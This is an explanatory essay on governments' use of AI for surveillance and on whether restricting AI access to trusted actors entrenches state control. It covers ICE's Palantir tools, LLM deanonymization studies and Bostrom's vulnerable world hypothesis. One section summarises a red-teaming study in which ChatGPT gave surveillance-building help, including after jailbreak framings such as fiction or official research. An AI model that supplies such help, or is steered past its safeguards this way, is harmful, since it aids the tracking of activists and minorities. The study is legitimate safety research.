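# State misuse of AI for surveillance, and whether limiting AI to trusted actors entrenches control

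## Two kinds of misuse and the question of access

State misuse of AI for surveillance is a government's use of AI to monitor and control its own population, for instance by tracking its critics or searching everyone's messages for signs of dissent. It is hard to discuss separately from misuse by private individuals, because the usual remedy for individual misuse is to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted actors, and those actors are most likely to be governments and the companies they regulate.

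Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that advanced AI may increase the destructive capacity of both the most powerful people and the general population. Terrorists could use it to design a pathogen, and propagandists could flood public debate with lies tailored to each reader. Governments might respond with intense surveillance and try to keep AI in the hands of a trusted minority. They warn that this response "could easily become an overcorrection" and end in a totalitarian regime that AI makes very hard to dislodge.

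The pressure to control access arises because, when many people hold a dangerous tool, any one of them could cause a disaster, even without malice. If one research team publishes a biology model because it expects to save lives, it makes that decision for every other team, including those that thought publication too risky. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens, and they argue that AI assistants could raise the number by orders of magnitude. The estimate covers everyone with the ability, whether or not they would use it, and the increase is a conjecture without measurements to support it.

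The paper calls misuse "bottom-up" when individuals or small groups outside government use AI to cause serious harm. For example, a sect like Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, might use an AI model to help it make a deadlier weapon. Misuse is "top-down" when those who already hold power, above all governments, use AI to control or exploit the people under them. A ruling party could run every citizen's messages through a language model to find and arrest its opponents. Companies can also commit top-down misuse, and the paper raises concerns about corporations that use AI to manipulate their customers and drown out citizens in politics.

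The two kinds of misuse may involve the same technique, but they differ in the position of the person using the AI. In the case of disinformation, widely available persuasive AI could produce more falsehood than a society can cope with. If only a few actors control it, a government could use it to decide what people believe, perhaps through an official "fact-checking" system that gives correct answers on most topics and false ones about the government's own abuses.

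Hendrycks and colleagues therefore look for a balance, both in who gets access to AI and in how far governments may watch people. They propose four kinds of measure:

- **Biosecurity.** Developers of AI for biological research would face closer scrutiny and access controls, and developers of general models would remove biological data or skills from them. Public health bodies would invest in defences that have nothing to do with AI, such as testing wastewater for pathogens.
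- **Restricted access.** Companies would offer dangerous capabilities only through controlled cloud services, after screening their customers. Governments could limit access to computing hardware, and developers would have to show a minimal risk of catastrophe before open-sourcing a model.
- **Detection.** Researchers would build systems that spot unusual behaviour, such as a new disinformation campaign, and that attackers cannot easily fool.
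- **Liability.** Companies would answer in law for the harm their general-purpose models cause, which would give them a reason to prevent it.

In the paper's ideal outcome, no individual or small group could use AI to cause a catastrophe. Extremely dangerous systems either would not exist or would belong to a democratically accountable body, under strong checks and balances. Monitoring would stay at "the minimum level necessary to make risks negligible", and nobody could use it to suppress dissent. None of the four measures would itself create such a body, though elsewhere the paper recommends public control of general-purpose AI. Defenders of wide access object that all such measures centralise power.

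### Degrees of access

Restricted access is any arrangement that limits who may use an AI model or some of its capabilities. People often argue about it as a choice between open and closed models, which *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) rejects as a false dichotomy. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) distinguished six levels of release, from systems whose existence may be secret to systems whose components are all public. Her levels mostly describe how much of a system outsiders get, but which outsiders get it is a separate decision that matters more for the argument about surveillance. The arrangements below run from least to most restrictive and differ in who can see a use of the model, refuse it, or revoke the user's access.

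Open-weight models are at the open end of the range of access, because anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters (the "weights"). Nobody can see what users then do with them. The developer may have trained a model to refuse certain requests, but users can train the refusals away, and no one can recall the copies. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, attributed this difficulty to the kind of information software is. A hospital can disclose some facts about a patient and withhold others, but a developer can't disclose just enough of a model to allow only good uses. Microsoft researchers tried something similar with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive, by publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text at all or found substitute code online and had the full chatbot.

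Limiting a download to selected people is also unreliable, since any of them can pass the file on. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI at first offered only on its own servers. The weights leaked 12 days later. After a release, the only remaining barrier is hardware, since most people do not own what the largest models need to run.

When a developer offers a model as a public service with refusals, the model stays on the developer's servers, and users send it requests through a website or a programming interface. This is the basic form of what Shevlane named structured access. He divides the developer's safeguards into two groups. *Use controls* govern who may use the system and for what, by training the model to refuse certain requests or setting rules for customers. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from getting round those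 rules by altering the model or building a copy. For example, a developer can cap the number of requests so that nobody can collect enough answers to train an imitation.

His early example is OpenAI's language model GPT-3. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as picking keywords out of a text, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. This arrangement lets the developer see requests, refuse them, block users who break the rules, and withdraw a capability from everyone if it turns out to be harmful. But the developer may know very little about the person behind an account, and someone it blocks can try again under another name.

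Identity checks on customers, which banks call "know your customer", address that weakness. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how a provider of large amounts of computing power would verify who its customers are and what they intend, compare their names with watchlists, and keep a log of their activity tied to their identity. Developers have begun to do something similar with models. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company would extend its cybersecurity programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as putting less weight on restricting what models can do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. Safeguards may block a request for help with malware analysis on the public service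 but allow it from a verified defender. The developer can still see requests, refuse them and revoke access, but verified users lose their anonymity, and the log becomes a record of what identifiable people asked.

Proof of identity is not enough to join a vetted group of users; the developer chooses whom to admit. OpenAI's help page for the same programme lists three levels of access: the ordinary GPT-5.5 model, a version with narrower safeguards for verified defensive work, and a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for tasks such as writing working attacks to test a system with its owner's permission. Approval is not automatic, even with a purchase, and approved users still face some refusals. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* limits customers to approved purposes, bars them from sharing their access, and lets the company suspend them at its "sole discretion". Government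 bodies have a separate tier, which excludes offensive operations. OpenAI also warns that it may limit the more permissive models where it cannot see how they are used, for instance where a customer has arranged for it to keep no data.

The reasoning behind such groups is that capabilities that help attackers often help defenders too. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends giving defenders a head start, and choosing them by how securely they can handle the model and how much others depend on their work. In its example of a potentially high-risk system, software suppliers and operators of critical infrastructure could get controlled access, while small businesses and the general public would get none.

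So far, developers have decided who gets access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes this about earlier schemes, including those of Solaiman and Shevlane, and proposes that regulators run the tiers instead. When a government approves the list of users, officials decide whom to add or remove. The developer still operates the service, so it can see requests and refuse particular ones, but it cannot admit a customer officials have rejected. The United States came close to this in June 2026, when OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to roughly 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users*.

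The most restrictive option is to let only the state use a model. *Asymmetry by Design* allows for an extreme in which only the developer and governments may use the most dangerous capabilities. In one of its sample schemes, an operator, possibly a government, keeps such a system to itself and uses it to test other organisations' defences on their behalf. If the state runs the model on its own machines, even the developer may be unable to see how it is used. Officials then see, refuse and revoke one another's uses, and outsiders can do so only where the law gives a court, a legislature or an inspector the power. Unless the model is stolen, this arrangement prevents bottom-up misuse of that particular model, but it adds nothing to the existing restraints on top-down misuse.

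### Using a model, watching its users, watching everyone else

Arguments about restricted access tend to combine three questions: who may use a model, who may monitor its users, and who may use AI to monitor everyone else. The arrangements above all address the first. They also affect the second, because a developer that admits people by identity and purpose needs to know both, and will want to check that users keep their promises. But restricting access does not determine how closely users are monitored. A company can log every request on a free public service, or it can design its monitoring to protect privacy, which Shevlane considers feasible. In either case, the monitoring covers only people who use the model.

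Mass surveillance, the collection or analysis of information about a whole population without individual suspicion, affects people who have never used an AI model. No arrangement on the scale of access settles whether a government may carry it out. A security service can run a downloaded open-weight model over intercepted messages without the developer ever knowing. A developer can also accept a government as a customer and forbid this one use. The Indian Express' *Anthropic resumes limited Mythos 5 rollout after US eases restrictions* mentions that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance. Being a trusted actor, meaning someone allowed a capability that the public lacks, therefore doesn't determine which uses are allowed.

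Shevlane relied on this distinction when he answered what he called an "obvious criticism" of structured access, that it centralises power in the hands of developers, who have a commercial interest in the outcome and may answer to no one. He replied in part that developers need not make the decisions, since governments or independent civil society bodies could set the standards for who gets access to what. He also doubted that distributing a technology distributes power. Drawing on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, he argued that a person who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it as they like but no say over how others use it. Many AI tools also favour people who already have authority, money or data. An employee, for example, cannot simply put the boss under AI surveillance. Shevlane suggested that structured access might even protect people from the state, if developers denied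 their systems to governments that wanted them for political repression.

The two parts of that reply conflict. A developer can refuse a foreign government that has no power over it, but refusing its own government is harder, especially if that government also sets the rules of access, as Shevlane proposed it might. The company would then need the government's permission to refuse its request. Shevlane's point about unequal benefits is stronger. It is a reason not to assume that wide release by itself limits surveillance, but it does not show that restriction would limit surveillance either.

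There are three competing views on who should have access to powerful AI. The first is that dangerous capabilities should stay with trusted actors, and that governments should watch closely enough to stop attacks before they happen. The second is that access should be wide, so that no government or company has powerful AI that everyone else lacks. The third is that restricting access is acceptable only if laws, contracts and technical controls bind those who keep it.

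## How AI lowers the cost of watching a population

The disagreement between these views depends partly on how much AI adds to governments' power to watch people. Governments watched their populations long before AI, and surveillance has always involved four steps: collecting data, linking the records to one person, interpreting them, and acting on the result. Each step took a lot of labour, and a shortage at one step wasted the effort spent on the others. A police force that records every phone call learns little if it has nobody to listen. So far, AI has reduced the labour needed for linking and interpretation more than for the other two steps.

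### Collecting data

To collect information on someone, a security service once had to send an officer to follow them, open their post or question their neighbours. Phones, cars and websites now produce much of that information before any official asks for it, though AI is not the main reason for this change. In *The US just got an AI layer for immigration*, Jacobs lists the sources open to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants. They include driver's licence records, Social Security data, court and jail systems, and commercial files on people's utilities, phones and finances. ICE also buys location data that advertising brokers gather from phone apps.

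AI reduces the labour of watching a population by turning pictures into records that a computer can search. Somebody has to watch the footage from an ordinary camera, but a licence-plate reader logs each passing car automatically. Flock Safety, a private company, has more than 80,000 such readers across the United States, according to Straight Arrow's *In the modern surveillance state, someone's always watching*. Flock has no formal contract with ICE, but local police forces run searches for the agency. Border officers have also asked police to look up people who attended protests against deportations. These searches are examples of function creep, the use of a system for purposes other than the one that justified it.

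It is also hard to say who should be accountable for such a search, since one body owns the cameras, another runs the query and a third uses the result. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems in six countries, including Flock's, and concluded that fragmented systems can escape oversight because they divide accountability among so many parties.

### Linking records to one person

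A record is much more useful to an investigator once it is linked to a name. This used to be difficult because different offices spelled the same name differently or held an old address, and many records, such as photographs and anonymous posts, had no name at all.

Software that merges databases deals with the first problem. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, built a system called ImmigrationOS for ICE. As Jacobs describes it, the system is designed to combine criminal records and immigration files from separate databases, put names and addresses into a standard form, and work out which entries belong to the same person even when the data is incomplete. This description doesn't establish how often the system mistakenly merges the records of two different people.

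Face recognition software converts the geometry of a face in a photograph into numbers and looks for the closest match in a database, so an officer can try to identify a stranger who carries no papers and says nothing. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, lists one such app, *Mobile Fortify*, in its public inventory of AI systems and gives its purpose as confirming people's identities in the field. Officers photograph a face with a phone, and the app compares it with hundreds of millions of stored records. According to a report by three advocacy groups, summarised in Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*, the app has been used more than 100,000 times during immigration operations.

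ICE told lawmakers that its facial recognition app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status, which officers should trust over a birth certificate. But 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports an official's testimony that the app returned two different names, both wrong, when officers used it on a detained woman in Oregon. One case can't establish an error rate, but it does show that the app's results aren't definitive. If the app were wrong once in a hundred uses, 100,000 uses would produce 1,000 mistakes. MeriTalk quotes a DHS statement that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models behind the app, so ICE may not know the actual error rate.

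Anonymous writing was harder to link to a person than a face was. Researchers showed years ago that they could name some Netflix users by matching their anonymous film ratings with public reviews elsewhere. But *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) points out that such attacks took expertise, custom engineering and a lot of manual work. They also needed structured data, such as ratings, and most of what people post online is ordinary prose.

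*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models remove that obstacle. The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers already knew who they were. A language model summarised each user's posts and stripped out names, handles and links. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify the user. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and declined to guess in nearly all the other cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, where a human investigator might need hours.

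In a second experiment, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The system condensed each account's posts into a short biography and shortlisted the 100 biographies closest in meaning to the LinkedIn profile. One model picked the likeliest match, and a stronger model checked it and gave a confidence score. Ignoring matches with low scores made the system answer less often but more reliably. When the researchers set it so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for a version of the Netflix method.

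The method finds a smaller share of accounts as the pool grows, and a state would have far more than 89,000 accounts to search. With 90% of its answers correct, the method found 68% of accounts in a pool of 1,000 and 55% in the full pool of 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that it would find about 45% in a pool of a million.

The researchers accept that their results may overstate success against people who try hard to hide, since people who link their forum account to their real name are not trying very hard. Success also depends heavily on how much a person writes. When the team tried to match Reddit users across film forums by their opinions alone, with 90% of matches correct, they found 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

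A later study, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), better shows the gap between test conditions and real ones. The researchers generated 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people, all of whom had introduced themselves by name on Reddit. The five best set-ups identified 47–48% of them. Masking names and places in the text helped little, because at least one model still identified 85% of a sample of interviews that models had identified before. Among 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had anonymised and published, however, the researchers could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true number may be higher, because nobody outside Anthropic has the answers to check against.

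These results suggest that a government might well fail to identify one particular anonymous critic, but would have some success, at a few dollars each, if it were content to unmask whichever critics it could. The rest could not know whether they were next. Most of the models' guesses in Wen and Li's tests were wrong, but the models' confidence ratings helped separate the correct guesses from the wrong ones. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, keeping only the answers the model rated as highly confident raised the share of correct ones from 18–45% to 89–97%.

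Restricting access would do little to stop this. Two of the five best set-ups used open-weight models. Lermen and colleagues doubt that a developer could spot the activity even on a hosted service, because each step looks like harmless summarising, searching or ranking.

### Interpreting what people say and do

The most obvious limit on mass surveillance used to be the labor of reviewing what was collected. A government could tap many phone lines and copy many letters, but people then had to listen to the calls and read the letters.

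A rough calculation shows how far AI has lowered the cost of reading a population's text. Suppose a million people each produce about 7,500 English words a day, which is roughly 10,000 tokens, the units in which language models process text. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, a model could read all 10 billion tokens for $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year.

The same text is 7.5 billion words a day. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the job would take 62,500 full-time readers working every day. East Germany's Stasi, which historians often treat as the extreme case of a surveillance state, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 for a population of roughly 16 million, besides its many informants. That is fewer than 6,000 employees per million people, and many of them did work other than reading. Relative to population,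 reading everything in this example would take about eleven times the Stasi's staff.

The price is an assumption and covers only reading. A better model, a second pass or a written report on each person would cost more. But the conclusion would hold even at a hundred times the assumed price, when the bill would be $36.5 million a year, or less than $600 for each human reader the model replaced. The agent that Lermen and colleagues built provides a comparison from actual use. At its cost of $1 to $4 per profile, investigating all one million people once would cost $1 million to $4 million.

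The calculation leaves out two problems that money doesn't easily solve. The government must already have the text, which encrypted messaging can keep out of its reach. Officers must also deal with the model's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, they would have 1,000 innocent people to look into every day.

The uses governments have disclosed are much narrower than reading everyone's messages. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes a language model that summarises tips from the public and sorts them by urgency, so that ICE analysts know roughly what a tip says before they open it. Another ICE system produces a "Hurricane Score", which predicts whether an immigrant under supervision instead of in detention will break the rules. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* found both in the department's inventory. But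 the inventory can lag well behind practice. FedScoop reports that a tool for immigration interviews, which DHS classes as high-impact, ran for a year before the department listed it.

American media reported in early 2025 that the US government was using AI to review the social media accounts of student visa holders, under a programme called "Catch and Revoke". This would be closer to mass surveillance, because the government would be reading the posts of a whole group without suspecting any of them individually.

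Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, which mentions the programme, is mainly about intelligence agencies in the United Kingdom. The campaign group believes that they use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, and probably to gauge people's sentiments, map their relationships and predict their movements. It inferred this from leaked documents, procurement notices and cautious official statements, so it uses hedges such as "appear to be" and "likely". In 2024, the then heads of the CIA and MI6 confirmed that their agencies use AI to summarise material and find important information in "a sea of data", but they did not say whose data it was.

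*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) describes SKYNET, a US National Security Agency programme revealed in an earlier leak. SKYNET analysed data about the communications of 55 million people in Afghanistan and Pakistan, such as who contacted whom, to estimate how likely each person was to have links to terrorism. Language models extend the same kind of scoring to what people said.

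### Acting on the result

A score or a list of names has no effect until someone acts on it, and people still do most of that work. AI helps mainly by identifying where they should go.

China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform does this in Xinjiang, where the government has subjected Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities to intense surveillance and mass detention. According to research that Hussain and Vincent summarise, the platform links people's identity cards to their physical characteristics and continually checks for behaviour that the authorities take as a sign of unrest. Officials have sometimes intervened based on uncertain, probabilistic results. The platform therefore supports preventive policing, which means monitoring people and intervening to stop crimes before they happen. Because it joins all four steps in one system, a weak inference at the third step can lead directly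 to a police visit.

Sania and colleagues compared the platform with systems from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel and Russia. They found some of the same features, in different combinations, in both democracies and autocracies. Governments used administrative records for law enforcement or political punishment. Systems encoded traits that identify protected groups. Staff who were supposed to check the AI's output often did not do so properly. The comparison relies on public, English-language material about systems that governments prefer to keep secret, so it is better evidence that these features exist than of how common they are.

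The best-documented American example is ELITE, another Palantir tool for ICE. 404 Media's *'ELITE'* revealed it in January 2026 from internal ICE material. Officers see possible deportation targets as points on a map. Clicking on a point shows the person's name, photograph and date of birth, and a 0-to-100 score for how likely they are to be at the listed address. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* explains that officers can also draw a line around a neighbourhood and get a list of everyone in it whom they might arrest. In its documents, ICE calls places with many such people "target-rich". To plan an operation like this by hand, officers would have to check each address in several databases.

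DHS describes ELITE much more modestly. It states that ELITE uses commercial language models only to extract addresses from documents such as warrants and criminal records, that officers check the results, and that the AI is not a primary basis for enforcement decisions. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) contrasts this description with the press reports and sworn testimony from ICE officers, and notes that it keeps ELITE out of the "high-impact" category, which would bring stricter rules. Both accounts may be accurate but incomplete. A language model that only extracts addresses can still determine which street officers visit, if they choose the street from a map of those addresses.

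Testimony in an Oregon court case supports that reading. One officer said that his team relied on the app to find people and had a verbal order to make eight arrests a day, according to Techdirt's *ICE Officers Admit To Arrest Quotas During Court Testimony*. He also conceded that "the app could say 100%, and it's wrong." The map shows people with an "immigration nexus", which another officer said could mean any past contact with immigration officials. That would include naturalised US citizens. A daily quota also gives officers a reason not to check doubtful addresses carefully.

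ELITE has not reduced the number of people ICE needs. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the app arrived just as the agency took on more than 12,000 new employees. Five ICE officials told Loftus that the app comes standard on every deportation officer's phone, and one recruit said new officers could open it before they had passed a full background check. Finding targets had become easy, but arresting them still took a hiring campaign. This need for staff is one of the older restraints on a government, and it would weaken if AI could also replace the officials and soldiers who might refuse an order.

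Once an agency has a surveillance tool, adding another source of data takes little extra work. *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* (Kimery, 2026) reports that ICE has analysed voter data on a large scale and plans to move this information, which citizens gave in order to vote, into the ELITE tool.

### Help with building surveillance tools

The four steps also require software, and governments used to need skilled programmers to write it. Language models can now do part of that work. In February 2025 OpenAI banned a group of accounts that it attributed to China, in a case it called "Peer Review". Citing the company's report, Hussain and Vincent write that the users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that monitored social media for human rights demonstrations. The users had also asked it to analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur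 rights protests.

The accounts also produced sales material that described sending the results to Chinese authorities, including embassies and intelligence agents. The requests for help are documented, but the claim about who received the results comes from a sales pitch, and sellers have reason to exaggerate their connections. After the ban, the users still had the code they had fixed and could continue with an open-weight model.

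Hussain and Vincent then tested how readily ChatGPT gives this sort of help. Between March and May 2026 they sent 110 requests to the free public website without logging in. The requests covered seven areas, including camera networks, the tracking of individuals, monitoring software and automated systems for watching activists. Fifty-five were plain instructions of the kind an ordinary user might type, and ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of them. It helped with 8 more when the researchers added a standard phrase designed to get round its safeguards. The other 55 requests tried to get round the safeguards from the start, for example by presenting the request as fiction or as official research, and 40 succeeded.

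The model answered 11 of 12 requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, its highest rate for any type of request. It refused most often when asked for disinformation or censorship. This may be because the purpose of a propaganda request is obvious, while designing a network of 500 cameras looks like an engineering problem. Some of the requests also have legitimate uses. For example, a city could want help with traffic cameras, or a company could want to monitor its own network.

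The percentages describe this set of requests, not how often ChatGPT complies in general. The researchers wrote the prompts by trial and error to bring out a range of harmful answers, and one person judged each answer as either help or no help, whatever its quality. Two language models that judged the same answers agreed with that person between 84% and 96% of the time, depending on the model and its instructions. More importantly, nobody compared the answers with what a web search would have found, so the study did not measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than with the best alternative.

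The researchers accept that much of the information already exists in manuals and forums, but they think a chatbot helps by gathering it in one place, adapting it to the user's situation and answering further questions. A skilled surveillance engineer would gain little from this, but a state with few engineers could gain much more and would need only the free version of a chatbot.

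## The case for restricting access and preventing attacks early

If AI makes it cheap to watch a whole population, a government could find people planning mass murder as well as its critics. That possibility is central to the first of the three views, whose supporters argue that some technologies may be too dangerous for everyone to have, and that restricting access may not be enough without surveillance that stops attackers before they act.

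### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He argues that humanity has avoided drawing one through luck, and that it cannot put a ball back once it is drawn.

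Bostrom's main example is a different history of nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Any inventive science student could eventually have worked out how, and he expects that some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what happened.

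Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people and states have a wide range of motives. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

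Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and cannot be deterred. That would be over 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people, but the proportion is a guess that isn't based on data.

How dangerous people who want to cause mass destruction are depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. He notes that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. An AI model that guided amateurs through a virologist's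 work would make the pathogen scenario more likely, though how much current models help needs to be measured.

### Why the number of users matters

Suppose that N people can use a dangerous technology, and that each of them independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe with it over some period, such as a year. The chance that any one person causes no catastrophe is 1 − p. The chance that nobody does is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

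1 − (1 − p)^N

If each user independently has a probability p = 0.001 of carrying out an attack, the chance that at least one does is about 1% for 10 users, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. For 5,000 users it is over 99%, even though the individual users are no more dangerous. Bostrom likewise argues that as the number of independent actors grows, the probability that at least one of them acts approaches 100%.

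The users' chances are not fully independent, because some of the uncertainty is about the technology itself. Say there is a 50% chance that the technology doesn't work as a weapon for anyone, and a 50% chance that it does and p is 0.002. The average p is still 0.001, but the risk from 1,000 users falls from 63% to 43%, while the risk from 10 stays at about 1%. A small group is still far safer, though by less than under the simple formula. Copycats would also make the chances less independent, since Bostrom expects more people to consider mass destruction once somebody has carried it out. This would not change the chance of a first catastrophe, but more would follow it than if users acted independently.

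Users also don't all have the same p. Suppose ten of the 1,000 users each have a probability of 0.1 and the other 990 pose no risk. The average is again 0.001 and the total risk is about the same, at 65%. But a check that caught nine of the ten dangerous users would cut the risk to 10%, roughly as much as excluding 900 users at random. This is a reason to vet people as well as limit their number. Bostrom argues that closer screening of job applicants at biology laboratories could meaningfully reduce the risk from a new technology for the first few years, while only specialists in one kind of laboratory can use it.

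Vetting can also go wrong, since one trusted user with a 0.1 probability of misuse is as dangerous as about 100 average ones. This probability may also depend on a user's position. A government that alone controls a powerful technology might gain more from using it against people than a private user would. Bostrom puts dangers of this kind in a separate category, in which powerful actors have strong incentives to cause destruction. He writes that a handful of states able to launch a nuclear first strike would not be very alarming if only one such actor in a million would choose to do it, but they become alarming when an ordinary motive, such as fear of being attacked first, favours a strike. Restricting access therefore reduces risk only if the remaining users do not have much stronger reasons to misuse the technology.

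A small reduction in the number of potential attackers may achieve little. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual" and estimates that halving their number would lower the risk from easy mass destruction by perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. With one technology a single person might be enough, while another might require attacks on hundreds of cities. If the number needed could equally well lie anywhere across three to six orders of magnitude, halving the number of attackers covers only 5–10% of that range. The same reasoning favours strict limits on access over mild ones, since halving the number of users would also make little difference, but cutting it by a factor of 100 would cover between a third and two-thirds of the range.

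### Restricting access to AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the spread of capable AI "hackers and virologists" would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. They want states to keep such systems from terrorists, as states already try to do with nuclear material.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a nonproliferation plan with three parts. Compute security means controlling who gets the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. Information security means protecting the weights of dangerous models from theft. AI security means putting safeguards on the models themselves, including checks on customers. Each part depends on the others. Customer checks are useless against somebody who has stolen the weights, and protecting the weights achieves less if an attacker can buy enough chips to train a similar model.

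Customer checks are meant to let useful research continue, since a verified virologist could still get answers that the public could not. In the formula, the checks lower N by excluding most of the public and lower the average p by selecting who remains. They work less well against an insider with a real job and a good reason to ask. The United States tightened its vetting of people who work with dangerous pathogens in response to an anthrax attack in 2001, but Bostrom notes that attackers can look for countries with weaker rules. He adds that existing controls focus on samples of microorganisms, although information and technology are increasingly the greater concern.

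Hendrycks and colleagues argue that some fields favour the attacker, in reply to supporters of wide access, who often say that defenders can use powerful AI to stop attackers if everyone has it. A new pathogen, for example, could spread around the world while doctors were still testing a vaccine, even if the doctors had the same AI as the attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore draw a red line at open-weight models with the skills of an expert virologist.

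Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect these measures to keep AI from every government. The security they recommend should be good enough to stop terrorists, which is much easier than stopping a superpower's intelligence services. This makes the plan more practical, but the most powerful states would still have the technology. Nonproliferation therefore offers little protection against top-down misuse, a danger they acknowledge. They also call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution". It gives societies time, which is valuable only if they use it to build defences, such as better systems for detecting new diseases.

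Bostrom's advice on biology is similar. Governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it, which would in effect be structured access for DNA. He also recommends stricter customer checks by biotechnology suppliers and background checks on staff in some laboratories. But he warns that such measures cover only some dangers and might work only for a time.

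### Why access controls might not be enough

Bostrom looks for a solution that would work against any kind of black ball and concludes that secrecy, control of materials and deterrence do not provide one.

Secrecy fails because other people can make the same discovery. In the example where nuclear weapons are easy to make, the physicist Leo Szilard finds the method first and wants his colleagues to stop publishing related work. Few will listen unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the secret. A government could close every university physics department, but dismissed researchers would wonder what it was hiding, and scientists abroad would carry on. Controlling materials works for enriched uranium, which is rare and hard to make, but it could not work for glass, metal and batteries. Deterrence works on people who fear punishment, but not on the apocalyptic residual, who by definition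 would attack even if they were certain to be caught.

Other options have similar limits. Bostrom thinks stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe. Delaying dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones can help, but some threats may never have an adequate defence. One laboratory's caution also achieves little if others go ahead with the work.

The remaining option for attacks by individuals is preventive policing. States would have to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. Bostrom illustrates an extreme version with the "High-tech Panopticon", named after an eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate.

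Everyone in it wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI uses hand movements, nearby objects and other clues to work out what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the recording to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and both AI and human supervisors check the officers for abuse. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most indoor spaces. The names are deliberately Orwellian, to remind readers of the other ways a government could use the system.

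Such a system would get around encryption, one of the main obstacles to reading a population's messages, because the cameras would see what people typed and what appeared on their screens. Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He also thinks savings on police, courts and prisons would plausibly more than cover the cost.

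The $140 is a hypothetical price chosen to show what would be affordable, not an estimate of the system's real cost. That cost would depend heavily on false alarms. If each person set off one a year and an officer took ten minutes to review it, the world would need about 740,000 full-time officers. At one false alarm per person per week, it would need more than 38 million.

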